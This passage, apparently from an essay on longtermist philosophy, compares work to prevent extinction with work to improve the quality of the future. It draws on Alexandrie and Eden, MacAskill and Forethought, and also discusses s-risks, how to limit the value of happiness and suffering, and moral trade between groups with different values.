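The result is stronger for catastrophes that destroy property as well as people. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half the factories, each survivor would have as much equipment as before. Wages would not change, people would have as many children as they would have without the war, and the population would stay at half the size it would otherwise have been. Alexandrie adds that if the war also destroyed half of all natural resources, none of the three models would predict a recovery. Preventing such a war would then have a ratio of 1, the same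 as preventing extinction.

By the same reasoning, saving a life could permanently enlarge the population if the person saved also received an average share of the world's capital. Alexandrie and Eden put the cost at $5,000 for bednets and $40,000 for the capital, so $100 would save about 0.0022 of a life. If the population is eight billion and 10²⁴ future lives are expected, that adds 275 billion lives in the long run. This is about a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for spending $100 on pandemics, and just over a quarter of their estimate for spending it on AI safety.

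Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend this scheme. It works only if the Barro-Becker model holds for ever, but cloning or digital minds could change reproduction completely. It also requires money that people would otherwise spend on consumption, because shifting existing investment would not increase total investment.

Their comparison between risks also assumes that governments already protect present people efficiently. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that killed all Americans would be worth over a trillion dollars to them. Forethought thinks actual spending is much lower than even self-interest would justify. If governments neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, an extra dollar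 spent preventing it would achieve more than Alexandrie and Eden's model implies.

Their argument shows that extinction is not the only event that could change the size of every later generation, but it does not address doubts about whether the future will be good. A permanently larger population would contain more happiness and more suffering, so anyone who opposes the survival programme because it would increase suffering has the same reason to oppose enlarging the population.

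### Making good futures better

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that survival is only part of what matters. He calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying the probability that we avoid a catastrophe this century by the value of the future if we do, measured as a share of the best future we could realistically achieve. His illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80 per cent for survival and 10 per cent for value, which give an expected value of 8 per cent of the best future.

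Making survival certain would raise the expected value of the future from 8 to 10 per cent of the best possible, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible without changing the chance of survival would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as large. Raising the quality of the future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as eliminating the risk of extinction.

Another argument is that the worlds we save from catastrophe are likely to be worse than average, because badly run worlds face more risk. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and will achieve 19 per cent of the best possible value if it survives. A badly run world has a 38 per cent risk and will achieve only 1 per cent. If our efforts prevent a catastrophe, we are 95 per cent likely to be in the badly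 run world. The future we save is therefore worth 1.9 per cent of the best possible value on average, compared with 10 per cent if the two worlds are weighted equally.

MacAskill regards the difficulty of improving the future as the strongest objection to his view. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules about the ownership of space or the rights of digital minds might need international agreement, and some people would oppose them. The work might also be too slow to have an effect before superintelligent AI arrives. Forethought replies that work on AI safety once looked almost impossible too, until researchers and new organisations made it practical.

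Forethought guesses that improving the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than ensuring survival but also 10 to 100 times harder, so these factors roughly cancel. Improving the future also has about a hundred times as much value at stake, so the estimates seem to favour it by a wide margin. MacAskill claims only that the two are of similar importance. His caution is reasonable because each factor is a guess, and an error in one could reverse the result.

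The five futures make survival look more valuable than it does in MacAskill's essay, because they include nothing better than Flourishing. Suppose a sixth future, with 1,000 lives at +10, were possible. It would be worth 10,000, so moving one percentage point of probability from Flourishing to it would be worth 90, whatever weight we gave to suffering. On the total view, this is six times the value of the steering programme. The steering programme is worth more than this shift if w is above 16, and a negative utilitarian would see no value in reaching the sixth future.

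### Can a great future contain some suffering?

MacAskill says that preventing s-risks is another way to improve the future and might be the top priority, depending on our values and what we can achieve. His series focuses on making good futures better, but one of its essays, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, implies that suffering could greatly affect how good those futures are.

The question arises for views that limit how much value happiness can add. We could apply the limit to happiness and suffering separately and then subtract, or subtract first and apply the limit to the balance. We can use the function x / (x + 1), used earlier for the saturation view, to compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and none of bad.

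| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each, then subtract | 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Subtract, then limit | 0.9 | 0.83 |

When we limit the value of good things and bad things separately, the single unit of bad makes the larger future worse. The effect could be extreme in a civilisation that had settled the whole reachable universe. Suppose that a utopia around one star already has half the greatest possible value, and that bad things count as much as good ones. Then one star system's worth of misery would lower the value of the entire civilisation by half the maximum.

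If we first subtract suffering from happiness, a small amount of suffering matters much less, but other results are strange. A million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness would cancel out, so the future would be no better than extinction. Adding one utopia around a single star would then make the future mostly great. If there is also no limit to how bad a future can be, a very small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so this view may favour extinction.

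Forethought finds it more natural to limit the value of happiness and the disvalue of suffering separately. Under that approach, once a future contains plenty of happiness, removing the remaining suffering is the main way to improve it. People who want a great future and people who want to prevent suffering would then have much the same priority, even if they disagreed about extinction.

### Cooperation between value systems

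The two invented programmes show how a compromise could work. Someone who gives suffering a weight of 100 loses 23 from a point of survival but gains 510 from a point of steering, so they would rather have both programmes than neither. They would accept up to about 22 points of survival for each point of steering, and even a negative utilitarian would accept about 15. Someone who holds the total view gains from both programmes. If the two sides instead opposed each other on survival, they could waste their money and have none left for steering.

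Althaus and Gloor recommend that people who worry about s-risks cooperate with those who want a large future, by helping to prevent things from going wrong in it rather than fighting efforts to bring it about. They think the bigger danger to both groups is that people who share neither group's concerns will determine what happens. The case for cooperation also counts against anything like Smart's world-exploder. Moral uncertainty of the kind Greaves and Ord discuss could lead even one person to look for a compromise between theories.

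Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives an everyday example of *moral trade*. Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. Both think the world is better as a result. Similarly, people who would be satisfied with a pleasant society in the Milky Way could leave other galaxies to total utilitarians, and both groups could get nearly everything they want.

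Trade could also help beings with no power of their own. If most people don't care about digital minds but could treat them well with little sacrifice, a minority who do care could offer the majority something in exchange for doing so. This would protect digital minds only if someone who cared about them had something to offer.

Agreeing on how to divide space is harder when one side objects to settling it at all. For some people with suffering-focused views, settling other galaxies might be a catastrophe however we divided them. They might accept it in exchange for strict limits on suffering, but a promise would do little good unless it could be enforced across enormous distances. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts much more reliable, which would help if it happened.

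Some values that look similar are also hard to combine. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less room to compromise with each other than either has with an environmentalist. The same could be true of two groups who each want as much of the universe as possible for a different kind of ideal mind.

Threats, which can also cause s-risks, are the most serious difficulty. Forethought notes that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small share of resources. Compassionate groups may also bargain at a disadvantage because they are less willing to make threats. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires large sacrifices. It is unclear whether everyone would accept a legal system that prevented threats, since groups that expect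 to gain from them would have a reason to refuse.
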